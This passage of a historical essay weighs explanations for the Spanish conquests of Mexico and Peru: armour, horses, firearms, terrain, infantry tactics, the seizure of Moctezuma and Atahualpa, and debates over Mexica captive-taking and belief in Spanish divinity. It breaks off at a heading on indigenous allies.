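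Metal only partly explains this. Townsend writes that metal armour made the Europeans nearly impervious to arrows, but many of them wore little of it. Plate was hot, heavy and quick to rust, and Testi (2025), in *De Ceriñola a Tenochtitlan*, notes that Cortés's men gave it up. According to How to Peru's *Weapons and Armor of the Spanish Conquistadors*, most foot soldiers wore a sleeveless mail vest that left their limbs exposed, and Cortés had quilted cotton jackets made, modelled on Aztec ones.

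In many fights, both sides wore the same kind of quilted cotton jacket, but it protected the Spaniards better. Its inventors had designed it to stop the arrows, darts and obsidian blades that the Spaniards faced, while Mexica warriors wearing it faced steel points. TheCollector's *Guns vs. Slingshots* reports that it also did surprisingly well against musket balls. Townsend, however, writes that shot and crossbow bolts went through it, and the old men who spoke to Sahagún's assistants remembered bolts passing through people.

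Stones were a bigger problem than arrows, since a heavy stone can break bones without piercing anything. An Andean slinger could crack a skull or snap a sword with a stone the size of an egg. In Mexico, the chroniclers disagreed about which missile was worst. Testi quotes the Tlaxcalan historian Diego Muñoz Camargo, who called the sling the Mexica's strongest weapon, and Francisco Cervantes de Salazar, who wrote that the Spaniards most feared the dart thrown from an atlatl.

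The historian Inga Clendinnen, whose work Townsend follows here, found that the Mexica killed Spaniards when they could, with a blow to the back of the head, which was how they executed criminals. They did sacrifice some Spanish prisoners, mainly to terrify the comrades who were close enough to watch. Weapons and Warfare, like many popular accounts, instead contrasts Spaniards who fought to destroy their enemies with Mexica who fought to take captives, a common explanation for the low number of Spanish deaths. If the Mexica had been holding back, the survival of so many Spaniards would be weaker evidence that armour protected them.

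### What a horse could do

Cortés landed with sixteen horses, and Townsend thinks three were enough to turn a desperate situation into a rout. A rider with a long metal lance could strike a man on foot before the man could reach him. His horse weighed several times as much as a man and could outrun one. Foot soldiers can withstand cavalry if they hold long spears in a close formation and trust each other not to run, but armies that had never seen a horse had no reason to train for that.

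Much of a horse's value came after the charge or away from the battle. Riders could catch those who fled when a formation broke, scout an enemy position and return before anyone cut them off, and decline a fight that looked bad. They also helped feed the army. Townsend describes small groups of armed horsemen surprising a village or market and returning with whatever the Spaniards needed. For an expedition living off a hostile country, this may have mattered as much as the charges.

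Horsemen also relied on other troops. Gonzalo de Sandoval, one of Cortés's captains, told his Tlaxcalan allies to stay back at the start of one fight so that they would not get in the way of the horses or come under fire from the crossbows and arquebuses. Testi uses this command to reconstruct the usual sequence of a battle, in which the shooters unsettled the enemy ranks, the riders struck from the flank or rear, and the swordsmen advanced behind their shields with the allied infantry in support. Douglas Daniel likewise considers infantry tactics and cavalry together critical to the victory in Mexico.

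Scholars who favour steel disagree about whether the sword or the horse mattered more. Restall points out that Francisco Pizarro preferred to fight on foot, where he could handle his sword better. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education), a reviewer of his book objects that Restall underrates the mounted lancer, against whom there was no effective defence.

An expedition of 1517 supports the reviewer. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took swords, crossbows and arquebuses to Yucatán but no horses, and the Maya killed nearly half his men and fatally wounded him. De Bruijn (2012), in *Global effects of the Military Revolution in the New World*, contrasts this with the success of Cortés, who came to the same region two years later with horses and more guns. The comparison is imperfect because Cortés also had about five times as many men, but Córdoba's defeat is still hard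 to reconcile with the idea that the sword mattered more than everything else combined.

### Crossbows and guns

Most specialists rank guns below both swords and horses, and the guns' slow rate of fire supports that ranking. Cortés landed with thirteen arquebuses. The World History Encyclopedia gives their rate of fire as one shot every 90 seconds, so the thirteen together fired fewer than nine shots a minute. A well-trained archer could shoot up to ten arrows a minute, according to *The Military Revolution and European Expansion*. De Bruijn cites a faster rate of one or two shots a minute for a skilled, uninterrupted shooter. Even at two shots a minute, the thirteen guns would have matched two or three archers at best.

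An arquebus fired slowly because it was complicated to load. A drill manual of 1608 breaks the process into about 42 movements, which the soldier made with a burning cord in one hand and gunpowder in the other. About one shot in eight misfired, and more in wet weather. The effective range was around 60 metres. De Bruijn cites the historian George Raudzens's estimate that early guns had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of hitting a man at about 90 metres. A soldier's standard issue was a pound of powder and twenty balls. He could use these up in ten or twenty minutes, and in the Americas he might wait months for more.

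The crossbow had a similar range to the arquebus and did not need powder or a lit match, but it was also slow. An experienced bowman could shoot six times while a crossbowman shot once. Damp spoiled gunpowder and rotted crossbow strings.

Testi notes that the arquebus was the only weapon of its day that could pierce a steel breastplate. That made it very useful in Italy, where Spanish arquebusiers helped to destroy a French army at Pavia in 1525. It was much less useful in Mexico and Peru, where the Spaniards' opponents didn't wear steel breastplates and a crossbow bolt or a sword was enough. Guns did frighten people, at least at first, and López de Gómara wrote that the arquebus caused more fear than harm.

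Testi disputes this low opinion most thoroughly. He argues that Cortés, who readily dropped equipment that did not work, would have dropped guns too if they had been ineffective, yet the share of shooters grew during the war. Using Díaz's numbers, he finds that crossbowmen and arquebusiers rose from 8 per cent of the foot soldiers in 1519 to 23 per cent at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Cortés's own muster of April 1521 gives only 14 per cent, and it is the better source because he wrote it down soon afterwards. The share rose on either count, and it seems to have kept rising. Espino López, in *Sobre el buen hacer del conquistador*, describes a column later led by the captain Luis Marín, which had 27 horsemen fit to fight, 60 men with swords and shields, 15 crossbowmen and 8 arquebusiers. Shooters therefore made up more than a quarter of its foot soldiers.

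Testi is also more convincing than Restall on volley fire, in which some men shoot while others load. Restall writes that Europeans had not yet developed it, but Testi quotes the historian Paolo Giovio's description of Spanish arquebusiers doing it at Bicocca, near Milan, in 1522. Díaz remembered some of Cortés's crossbowmen and arquebusiers firing while others loaded, though they had only a few dozen weapons, compared with the thousands of guns at Bicocca.

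Testi quotes a letter in which Cortés says he sent men to Santo Domingo to buy horses, crossbows, powder and other arms, because foot soldiers with shields were of very little use alone. This is weak evidence against the view that the sword mattered most, because all his men already had swords and he was asking for what he was short of. The letter shows how much he valued another horse, but it doesn't show how he would have fared without steel. Testi is most convincing on sieges, where crossbows and guns could hit Mexica defenders who stood on rooftops and behind canals and barricades, out of reach of any sword.

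An expedition to what is now Colombia suggests that the Spaniards could win without guns in open country. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out in April 1536 with about 800 men and 80 horsemen. Hunger, disease and the climate killed most of them, and a flood ruined their remaining powder and crossbow strings. Fewer than 200 soldiers and 60 horses reached the high plains of Bogotá after nine months. They still defeated the Chibcha-speaking peoples there, and de Bruijn credits Quesada's mounted lancers.

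### Open ground in Mexico

Quesada's fortunes improved when he reached a plain, and Townsend sees the same pattern in Mexico. She argues that the Spaniards were "nearly invincible" on open ground outside Tenochtitlan. Her best evidence is a remark by Cortés about the campaign after the Noche Triste. When a Spaniard died of his wounds after several weeks and numerous battles, Cortés mourned him as the first of his company to die on that campaign. Townsend implies that no nearby village chief could have claimed as much.

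Cortés had good reason to boast, but he would have found it difficult to hide Spanish deaths from the survivors. However, he counted only Spaniards. Thousands of Tlaxcalans also fought in those battles, and if they suffered most of the deaths, the low Spanish losses do not prove much about armour. The battles of September 1519 partly answer this objection, because Cortés also lost very few men then, when he had only some hundreds of indigenous allies to share the casualties.

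Townsend thinks that Moctezuma drew the same conclusion about open ground. He seems to have tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed while they were still far away, but he sent no army to meet them when they came near the capital. By then he knew that they won battles in the open. Even if he could have beaten them with greater numbers, the casualties would have been enormous, and his subjects put up with Mexica rule partly because it brought them peace. A slow and bloody victory outside his own city might have lost him the empire. This is Townsend's inference, since no record of Moctezuma's deliberations survives, but it explains his behaviour better than terror of returning gods does.

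If she is right, steel and horses let a few hundred men enter Tenochtitlan without a fight, because Moctezuma had worked out how much he would lose in a battle. According to HistoryNet, Cortés never commanded more than 1,300 Spaniards.

### The siege of Cuzco, 1536–37

The siege of Cuzco is a hard test of this argument, because Manco chose when to attack and his people had had more than three years to study Spanish weapons. He gathered his army in secret while Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, was away in Chile with several hundred Spaniards. By HistoryNet's count, 196 Spaniards were in the city when the siege began in May 1536. Of these, 110 were on foot, which leaves at most 86 horsemen. The Spaniards also had some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies and a handful of African and Morisco slaves. Pedro Pizarro, who took part in the defence, described most of the foot soldiers as thin and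 scrawny.

Spanish estimates of Manco's army ranged from about 100,000 to 200,000 men. These figures are unreliable because conquistadors tended to exaggerate the number of their enemies. Even if the army had only 20,000 men, it outnumbered the Spaniards and their allies by nearly thirty to one.

Manco's men had clearly planned for horses. When Hernando Pizarro sent riders into the hills to probe the Inca positions, slingers drove them back with a heavy barrage of stones. The besiegers shot red-hot stones into the thatched roofs and burned most of the city, leaving the Spaniards with little more than the main square and the large buildings beside it. To stop the horses, they blocked the streets, dug pits, flooded fields and threw bolas, which are weights joined by cords that wrap around an animal's legs. The Spaniards held on because foot soldiers and allies cut the cords, filled the pits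 and pulled down the barricades, and the riders then charged through the gaps.

The defenders could not hold out indefinitely, so they set out to capture Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city from which the Incas were attacking them. Juan Pizarro, another of the brothers, broke out with about fifty horsemen and circled to its far side. He could not wear his helmet because of an injured jaw, and a stone from the walls gave him a fatal head wound. After several days of fighting, the Spaniards and their allies climbed in with ladders and took the fortress.

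Manco could no longer take Cuzco easily, but the Spaniards could not end the siege. Many of Manco's soldiers went home to tend their fields, while Spanish horsemen rode out to seize maize and llamas. The deadlock lasted until Almagro came back from Chile in the spring of 1537.

Steel and horses had therefore kept fewer than 200 Spaniards alive for almost a year against a large and well-led army. This is strong evidence for Guilmartin's argument. It also roughly fits Restall's view that steel let the Spaniards hold out until native allies could save them, though at Cuzco the final rescue came from other Spaniards. Restall does not believe steel could have won by itself. He thinks the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of steel, disease or native disunity had been missing.

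### The relief columns

Francisco Pizarro sent several columns from Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast, into the mountains to relieve his brothers. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui let them march into narrow gorges, where his men blocked the way and rolled boulders from the heights. Almost all of the about seventy horsemen under Gonzalo de Tapia died, as did almost all of the about sixty under Diego Pizarro. Altogether, Quizo's forces killed nearly 200 Spaniards, about as many as were defending Cuzco.

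Tapia had over four times as many horses as Cortés had landed with, but they did him no good because horses cannot charge up a cliff, and swords were useless against boulders. The Spaniards had already had some warning of this in Mexico. Townsend mentions at least two ambushes in gorges there that each killed more than forty of them.

Quizo then took his army down to attack Lima, which stands on flat land near the sea. As he led his men across the plain, the Spanish cavalry charged, killing him and many of his captains. He had repeatedly beaten similar Spanish forces in the previous few months, so his defeat illustrates how much depended on the terrain. Indigenous allies also helped defend Lima, however, so the cavalry was not solely responsible for the victory.

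Skeletons found in a cemetery near Lima may date from this fighting. The History Blog's *Incas slaughtered without swords* (2010) describes one skull with two holes that fit an early, low-velocity gun, and another with three small rectangular openings, probably from a weapon with steel spikes. Three more skeletons had injuries likely caused by Spanish weapons. Others had fractures that probably came from Inca weapons, which suggests that other Andeans killed some of these people. None of the skeletons had sword wounds. This counts somewhat against Restall's argument, although the sample is small and a thrust through the belly may leave no mark on bone.

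### Can weapons explain the result?

In a 1995 article, Raudzens asked why the Aztecs had been conquered and set out to test military superiority as a cause of European colonial conquests before the industrial age. Cortés's men had swords, armour and horses both when they fled Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and when they took it in August 1521. Their weapons changed little in between, so this equipment alone cannot explain why they lost the first fight and won the second. Other causes have to explain the difference, such as the epidemic, the brigantines or the much larger allied army.

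Steel could still have been a necessary cause of the conquests even though the Spaniards always had it. Several hundred Spaniards survived the Noche Triste and fought their way back to Tlaxcala, and it is hard to imagine them doing so with wooden clubs. The objection counts against the claim that steel was decisive, but not against Guilmartin's claim that steel made the other advantages effective.

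Some military historians give more credit to the way the Spaniards used their weapons than to the weapons themselves. In *Las Indias y la tratadística militar hispana*, Espino López argues that a new infantry formation from the Italian Wars gave Cortés his advantage, more than firearms or cavalry did. In a later book, *Vencer o morir*, he stresses European arms and ways of thinking, but holds that the conquest would have been impossible without indigenous alliances.

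Terrain limited the Spanish advantage more than Townsend's phrase about near invincibility suggests. Central Mexico and the Andes are full of gorges, and Quizo showed that a good general could use them against the Spanish. But farmland, storehouses and cities mostly lay in broad valleys or on the coast, and a ruler who wanted to keep them eventually had to fight there. Quizo had to come down from the mountains to take Lima. Manco instead withdrew to Vilcabamba, where steep forested country protected a small Inca state for 35 years, but he gave up nearly all the empire's land and people.

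Indigenous soldiers also learned quickly. The Mexica fixed captured lances to use against riders and made extra-long spears, with which they sometimes killed a horse and pulled its rider down. Their canoemen zigzagged so fast that the Spaniards could not aim guns at them. In Peru, when Hernando Pizarro attacked Manco's base at Ollantaytambo, Manco turned a river onto the plain to bog down the horses and appeared on horseback himself, with a lance. Some of his men used captured firearms. Meddens and Lane, in *Ploughing up the battlefield*, agree that Andeans adapted their methods quickly, but add that many fundamentals of their warfare took longer to change.

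Captured weapons came without the supplies and skills needed to keep them in use. The Mexica could use a captured lance at once, but a cannon was useless without powder and someone who knew how to fire it, so when they captured one they sank it in the lake. They tried to make captured crossbowmen shoot at the Spaniards, or possibly teach Mexica warriors to do so, but the bolts flew wide. A captured sword could arm one man, but nobody in either empire could forge another. Townsend considers ships more important than any weapon the Spaniards carried, because ships could keep bringing more. Three arrived in early 1521 with men, horses and arms, while Cortés was preparing the siege of Tenochtitlan.

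## The case for tactics, surprise and the capture of rulers

The Spaniards also fought in ways the Mexica had never faced. Daniel (1992), in *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs*, argues that this is why they won their battles. Spanish foot soldiers kept a tight, drilled formation that Mexica infantry could not break, and their horsemen could ride through and scatter large bodies of warriors, at least on open ground. Daniel thinks historians who explain the conquest by technology or Mexica beliefs make it look inevitable because they pass over what happened on the battlefield.

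### Open and close order

Men in a close-order formation stand almost shoulder to shoulder and move together on command, while men in an open formation have space around them. Ross Hassig, on whose work Daniel relies, believes that Mexica warriors stood about six feet apart to leave room to swing a macuahuitl, perhaps with spearmen in the gaps. They entered battle in units under their own banners, but once the lines met, each man fought more or less alone. The line was only deep enough to stop the enemy from breaking through, so a unit whose front gave way was likely to run.

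A man who thrusts with a sword needs much less room than one who swings his weapon. If the Spaniards stood at half the Mexica spacing, two of them would face each warrior, and each Spaniard's shield would help cover his neighbour. Díaz wrote that in the fighting against Tlaxcala the Spaniards did not dare break formation, because anyone who left the ranks to chase an enemy captain came back wounded or not at all.

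Spanish infantry had developed these methods in Italy, where the general Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba combined pikemen, arquebusiers and swordsmen in units that protected one another. Spanish commanders also regrouped their men to suit each fight. Before marching back to Tenochtitlan, Cortés divided his foot soldiers into nine companies of sixty and his horsemen into four squadrons of ten.

Cortés's cavalry did more than cavalry usually did in Europe, where pikemen could stop a charge and horsemen had come to play a supporting role. Machiavelli's ideal army, described in 1521, had no more than 300 horsemen in a force of 6,000. At Cintla, on the Gulf coast, thirteen horsemen routed a large army that was already fighting the Spanish infantry.

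Daniel's argument about cavalry is better supported than his argument about infantry. He admits that how the Mexica formed up for battle is mostly conjecture. Martin (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire*, quotes Díaz on Mexica warriors "charging with closed ranks" and on Tlaxcalans "in close formation". Both scholars depend heavily on Díaz, who may have meant only that the warriors advanced in a dense mass. Cortés wrote that in one battle his enemies were so numerous that they got in each other's way, which sounds much more like a crowd than a line of men six feet apart.

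### Otumba, July 1520

Daniel's main example is the battle near the village of Otumba, within two weeks of the Noche Triste. The Spaniards were retreating towards Tlaxcala with their surviving allies when a large Mexica army met them. Cortés had formed a square, with the men who could still fight on all four sides and the wounded in the middle.

Daniel divides the battle into four phases. First the two armies met, and the Spaniards probably closed their ranks as the Mexica approached. The Mexica then tried to surround the Spaniards, but the Spanish infantry and their allies held them in close fighting, which left the Mexica's flanks and backs exposed. Next the horsemen, in parties of five, charged through the Mexica ranks, turned and charged again. Cortés told the infantry to aim for the enemy leaders. Finally, with their formations broken and their chief commanders dead, the Mexica fled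 and the Spaniards chased them.

The archaeologist Brian Fagan thinks the death of the leaders decided the battle because the ordinary soldiers lost heart. Daniel thinks it mattered because the leaders carried the standards their men used to keep direction, so a unit that lost its leader could fall apart. But a junior officer could take over, so Daniel gives more weight to the charges and to the Spaniards' unbroken square.

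The Mexica version supports him on the main points. Sahagún's informants remembered that their side rushed at the Spaniards to surround them, and that few of those who came close survived. The Spaniards won this battle with exhausted horses and many wounded men, so their equipment was hardly at its best. The victory only allowed them to escape. Daniel nevertheless claims that battles in the open decided the fate of the Mexica, arguing that Cortés could not have besieged Tenochtitlan without first surviving Otumba and then winning the fights that cut the city off.

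### How the Mexica adapted

The Mexica soon adapted to cavalry. They dug pits for the horses, fixed captured sword blades to poles, and fought inside towns when they could. They had their greatest successes in tight places, especially on the causeways, where the Spaniards had no room for their formation. At the lakeside town of Xochimilco, massed warriors with long spears stopped a charge at a bridge and dragged Cortés from his horse. Spanish foot soldiers and indigenous allies rescued him.

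They were just as inventive on the water, where they drove stakes into the lakebed to block the brigantines and armoured their canoes against crossbow bolts and shot. Townsend adds that they secretly opened a dike to trap the Spaniards on an island with a single causeway to the shore, and once lured two Spanish boats into the shallows and captured them.

Hassig explains that most of these methods were static. A pit, for example, worked only if a horse came to it. To beat cavalry on a plain, the Mexica needed blocks of spearmen who could march, turn and stand together under a charge. Hassig thinks they did not adopt such formations because retraining professional warriors would have taken a long time and closely packed men would have been easy targets for guns. Since Cortés had only a few dozen slow handguns, lack of time seems the better explanation. Less than eleven months passed between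 Otumba and the start of the siege, and smallpox was raging in the city for two of them.

### What the Spaniards had learned in the Caribbean

Open battle was dangerous for a small force, and by 1519 the Spaniards had been trying safer ways to win for a quarter of a century. On Hispaniola in the 1490s, Alonso de Hojeda captured the chief Caonabo, reputedly by persuading him to try on polished shackles as a royal gift. In 1503 the island's governor, Nicolás de Ovando, made an apparently friendly visit to Anacaona, who ruled the west of the island. His men attacked the chiefs who had gathered to welcome him, burned many of them alive in a house, and later hanged Anacaona. In Panama, Vasco Núñez de Balboa seized a chief named Careta, then made him an ally and helped him against a neighbour.

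Cortés arrived on Hispaniola in 1504, while Ovando was still governor. Pizarro crossed Panama with Balboa in 1513 and had been in the region for more than twenty years when he reached Cajamarca. Both men had learned that people might hesitate to attack while strangers held their ruler, that meetings and festivals brought the leading men together, and that a captured chief could be more useful alive. Cortés took several coastal chiefs hostage in 1519 to protect the men he left at Vera Cruz. On the road to Tenochtitlan, his force massacred many people in Cholula; he said they were about to ambush him. Alvarado's attack on the dancers at the festival of Toxcatl the next year followed the same pattern, but it set off the revolt that drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan.

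The rulers the Spaniards captured had no record of earlier seizures to learn from. Moctezuma had the sea watched from 1517 but knew nothing of what had happened to Anacaona. Atahualpa had apparently not heard of the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier.

### Cajamarca, 16 November 1532

The capture of Atahualpa was the most successful use of these methods. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) describes it as the violent betrayal of ongoing negotiations. Pizarro and Atahualpa had exchanged messages as the Spaniards climbed into the highlands. When Pizarro reached Cajamarca, he sent horsemen to Atahualpa's camp, a few miles outside the town, with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies for him. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. He gave the riders maize beer, which to an Inca meant that they were now his subjects.

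While these men were still in the camp, the other Spaniards began to prepare an ambush. They put their cannon on a ceremonial platform in the plaza and hid horsemen in the buildings around it. They spent the night expecting to be attacked, and one witness recalled that men wet themselves from fear. They stayed in position all the next day while their gunners watched the Inca procession and reported its progress.

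Atahualpa came slowly, in a litter, and had sent no armed troops ahead. His bodyguards carried no weapons, and they sang as they cleared stones and grass from the narrow causeway into the town. Some others in his retinue had slings. He reached the middle of the plaza in the late afternoon and found it empty. He thought the Spaniards might have fled, but the people he sent into the buildings found them hiding there.

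Atahualpa knew where the Spaniards were before the ambush, and their hiding may have made them look afraid. He ordered them to come out, as an Inca ruler could order his subjects, and demanded payment for what they had stolen and the people they had killed on their way. The attack still surprised him because he did not expect 168 men in the middle of his empire to attempt one.

The friar Vicente de Valverde came out with an interpreter and a religious book and spoke about the Catholic faith. When Atahualpa rejected the book, Valverde withdrew and Pizarro gave the signal. The guns fired, and the horsemen rode out into the crowd. Pizarro led his foot soldiers to Atahualpa's litter, where they hacked at the bearers until it toppled and he could drag Atahualpa away. The other Spaniards kept killing the people who could not get out of the plaza.

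Nobody in the Inca camp left an account of why the army did not attack afterwards, but Covey's narrative suggests several reasons. Dusk was near, and Atahualpa's veterans were not in the plaza. Many were still in camp, waiting their turn on the causeway. By the time the army could have organised an attack, the Spaniards held Atahualpa, and an assault might have killed him. They then let him gather his court in the palace and rule from captivity, which gave the only man who could order a rescue a strong reason not to. He offered to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver in return for his freedom.

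Covey accuses Diamond of turning this ambush into a battle that changed the world. His criticism damages any argument that uses Cajamarca to compare Spanish and Inca weapons, since most of the people in the plaza were unarmed. The siege of Cuzco is a much better test. Covey also points out that the Spaniards did not believe they had conquered an empire that evening. They were following the practice of holding a ruler for ransom, which they knew from ballads about El Cid, the medieval Spanish hero, and from recent news. Spanish forces had captured Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII had surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in Rome in 1527. Both men bought their freedom with money and political concessions.

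Covey is less convincing when he says that Atahualpa was merely a rebel governor with no legitimate claim to the throne. The Incas had no fixed rule of succession, and Atahualpa's generals had just won the civil war. The strongest army in Peru obeyed him, which made him worth capturing. Pizarro held him for eight months, which gave Atahualpa's people time to collect the ransom and Spanish reinforcements time to arrive. But after executing him, Pizarro had to find another Inca prince to rule through, and that arrangement ended with Manco's revolt.

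### The arrest of Moctezuma

In the traditional account, Cortés had done the same thing in Tenochtitlan thirteen years earlier. Díaz del Castillo, in a chapter available as *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, remembers a night of prayer before the attempt. In the morning Cortés took five captains, Díaz and two interpreters to Moctezuma's palace, while the horsemen kept their horses saddled. One interpreter was Marina, an enslaved woman who had become Cortés's main go-between. Cortés's pretext was that a Mexica official named Qualpopoca had killed some Spaniards near the coast. According to Cortés, they talked for more than four hours before Moctezuma agreed to move into the Spaniards' quarters. Cortés later had Qualpopoca burned to death in public and kept Moctezuma in irons that day.

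Townsend, who follows Francis Brooks in dating the arrest to the spring of 1520, cites both the contradictions in Cortés's letter and his weak position in the city. He had about 500 Spaniards and depended on his hosts for food. When the people of Tenochtitlan later stopped feeding the Spaniards, the horses ate the straw mats off the floors. Townsend puts the city's population at a quarter of a million. Matthew Restall has since argued that the island could have held only about 60,000 people, which would still be 120 for every Spaniard.

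Other accounts of the winter do not fit a Spanish takeover. Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's captains, wrote that Cortés let nobody go more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. The earliest indigenous account, the Annals of Tlatelolco, probably dates from the 1540s and puts the arrest after Cortés had learned that he had to leave for the coast. The friar Diego Durán wrote that Moctezuma was confined for eighty days. Since Moctezuma died at the end of June 1520, that would put his arrest in early April.

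Molina Villeta (2024), in *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*, reviews this dispute and concludes that Cortés and Moctezuma negotiated an alliance. He notes that Cortés promised Moctezuma "all his liberty" and, in testimony of 1534, described a voluntary change of lodgings without using the word arrest. Díaz recalled the two men playing totoloque, a throwing game, and cheating and laughing. In petitions to the Crown, Moctezuma's descendants also said that he moved willingly and gave his lands to Charles V. Molina Villeta asks why Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, who disliked Cortés, would have supported this story if it was false.

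The petitioners wanted money. They were asking the Crown to pay for Moctezuma's service, and a willing vassal deserved a larger reward than a prisoner. Díaz also describes a threat rather than a friendly agreement. In his story of the arrest, Marina advises Moctezuma to go quietly with the Spaniards because otherwise he will die where he is. Molina Villeta is right that the two sides probably cooperated for months, but they would also have done so if Moctezuma was treating the Spaniards as guests until April.

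The later date makes the capture of Moctezuma much less important to the conquest. The capture cannot explain why the Spaniards survived the winter, and it did not keep them safe for long afterwards. When the city rose after the Toxcatl massacre, Moctezuma told the warriors to put down their weapons, and they ignored him. Spanish writers say that a stone thrown by his own people killed him, while several indigenous and mestizo writers say that the Spaniards stabbed or strangled him. A captive ruler was useful only while others obeyed him, and the Mexica nobility could choose a new one. By the time Moctezuma died, the Mexica had turned to Cuitlahuac.

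The earlier date survived partly because it made a better story. Letras Libres (2019) summarises Restall's view that Cortés centred his version of the conquest on his meeting with Moctezuma, a story in which the ruler submits to a brilliant captain. Cortés had legal reasons to tell it that way, and later writers also liked the story. López de Gómara boasted that no Greek or Roman had ever matched the arrest.

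### Did the Mexica fight to take captives?

Some historians think that Spanish tactics succeeded partly because Mexica tactics suited the war so poorly. On this view, Mexica warriors tried to take enemies alive for sacrifice, and so let Spaniards escape when they could have killed them. Prescott and Hugh Thomas made versions of this argument, as did Tzvetan Todorov, a literary theorist who wrote *The Conquest of America* (1982). The best-known phrasing is Inga Clendinnen's, that Mexica warriors "sought captives, not corpses".

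Isaac (1983) checked this claim against the chronicles of earlier wars and found massacres, burned towns and heavy battlefield deaths. In 1478 an Aztec army of at least 24,000 attacked the western kingdom of Michoacan. Chroniclers put the number who returned at either 3,100 or 400, and the rest seem to have died in the fighting. On some campaigns commanders ordered their men to take no prisoners, and Isaac found very few battles where the orders were to avoid killing. He concluded that the rulers fought mainly for tribute.

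Isaac's evidence is less independent than it looks. Three of his main sources, Durán, Tezozomoc and the Codex Ramírez, probably drew on the same lost chronicle, and writers of such chronicles tended to exaggerate bloodshed. But an author who wanted to glorify the Mexica through their captives would have had no reason to invent so many deaths. Isaac also concedes that common soldiers did want prisoners, because taking them was almost the only way for a commoner to rise into the nobility.

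Martin goes further and calls captive-taking opportunistic. He argues that the Mexica did not need many prisoners. Durán's figures imply 250 to 300 sacrifices a year in Tenochtitlan, and about half of the tested victims from its main temple had lived in the Valley of Mexico for at least ten years, which suggests that many were slaves rather than foreign soldiers. Mexica weapons were also poorly suited to taking people alive. In a test on a pig carcass, a replica macuahuitl could not cut bone, which casts doubt on the stories of severed horses' heads. But it cut flesh so well that a warrior who wanted a healthy prisoner would have chosen another weapon.

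Martin is too quick to dismiss the evidence in the Florentine Codex and the Codex Mendoza that warriors earned promotion by taking captives. The custom may have saved a few Spaniards. The men who dragged Cortés from his horse at Xochimilco had a chance to kill him and did not. But they may have had only seconds, and any army would like to capture the enemy commander.

The best evidence that the Mexica were not holding back is the war itself, in which they killed at least 400 Spaniards in one night on the causeways. Clendinnen found that they killed Spaniards when they could and sacrificed some to frighten the rest, which does not fit her own phrase about captives. Brading's *The Hunger of the Gods* describes besiegers hearing the great drum and watching priests and warriors drag their comrades up the temple steps. After the Mexica won one battle during the siege and sacrificed about forty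 captured Spaniards, many of Cortés's allies left him for a time.

The captive theory has long rested mainly on the "Flowery Wars" between the Aztec empire and its eastern neighbours, including Tlaxcala. Many writers thought that the Mexica staged these wars to obtain victims. In *The Aztec "Flowery War"*, Isaac argues that the empire tried hard to conquer the region but could not. The Tlaxcalans likewise told the Spaniards that they had survived by defending their land.

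### Did they think the Spaniards were gods?

Todorov's larger argument was about communication. He thought that the Spaniards asked what they should do, while the Mexica looked to omens and priests to learn what would happen. In his view, this made the Mexica bad at improvising, and a "paralyzing belief that the Spaniards are gods" left them helpless. According to *Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (Castany Prado, 2021), Todorov said he wrote as a moralist, not a historian. His book still makes a historical claim, and the pikes, pits and armoured canoes that the Mexica improvised are strong evidence against it.

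The claim that Nahuatl speakers took the Spaniards for gods rests largely on their calling them *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend shows that the word could also mean a powerful and unpredictable being, or a person who played the part of a god in a ceremony. Cortés once sent Heredia, an old, scarred, half-blind musketeer, to frighten a town's enemies as a *teotl*, a joke that makes little sense if the word meant a glorious divinity. Nahuatl speakers also needed some name for strangers with no known city or rank.

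The story that Moctezuma took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl has further problems. In Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, the Mexica identify an earlier captain, Juan de Grijalva, as Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which weakens the argument that Cortés was taken for the god because he arrived in the year the god was expected. Cholula, the city most devoted to the god, did not welcome Cortés as divine. Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl, found that the full legend first appeared when Sahagún edited the codex in the 1560s.

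Moctezuma acted like an experienced ruler with a dangerous problem. He had painters record the Spaniards' men, horses and ships, and relays of messengers reported every stage of their march. He offered them annual tribute to turn back. After the war began, the Mexica could still find the Spaniards ridiculous. During the siege, Cortés had his carpenters build a catapult, hoping the sight of it would terrify the city into surrender. Its stone went almost straight up and landed in the wrong place. The old men whom Sahagún's assistants interviewed remembered the Spaniards jabbing their fingers in one another's faces.

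Todorov was right that the two sides differed in what they knew. Moctezuma's priests searched their books and found nothing about the strangers. In late August 1520, within two months of Otumba, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels. Europeans could read printed reports of the Americas, while the Mexica could learn about Europe only from the men who had come to conquer them. Their ignorance made the Mexica easier to surprise, but it does not imply that they were in awe of the Spaniards.

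### Can tactics be separated from equipment?

The tactics Daniel describes depended on particular weapons, although he presents them as an alternative to technological explanations. The Spaniards could fight shoulder to shoulder because they could thrust with their swords, while the Mexica needed more space to swing the macuahuitl. The charges at Otumba required horses. Pizarro probably would not have tried to capture Atahualpa at Cajamarca without steel and horses. Men with clubs might have reached Atahualpa's litter, but they would have had much more trouble driving thousands of people out of the plaza afterwards.

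The clearest example of tactics winning without better equipment is a fight between Spaniards. In May 1520, Cortés attacked Narváez at night with a much smaller force and beat him. Both sides had steel, and Narváez had more horses and guns, so equipment cannot explain the result. Cortés had also spent days winning over Narváez's men with gold and promises, which made surprise easier. This kind of leadership gave Cortés an advantage, and it would have helped him just as much against the Mexica.

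Hostage-taking favored the Spanish partly because their own king was out of reach. Charles V was an ocean away, and the Mexica had no ships that could cross it. Moctezuma had Cortés in his city for months and could probably have seized him, but if the Mexica killed one captain, another could sail from Cuba, as Narváez did.

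## The case for indigenous allies and political division

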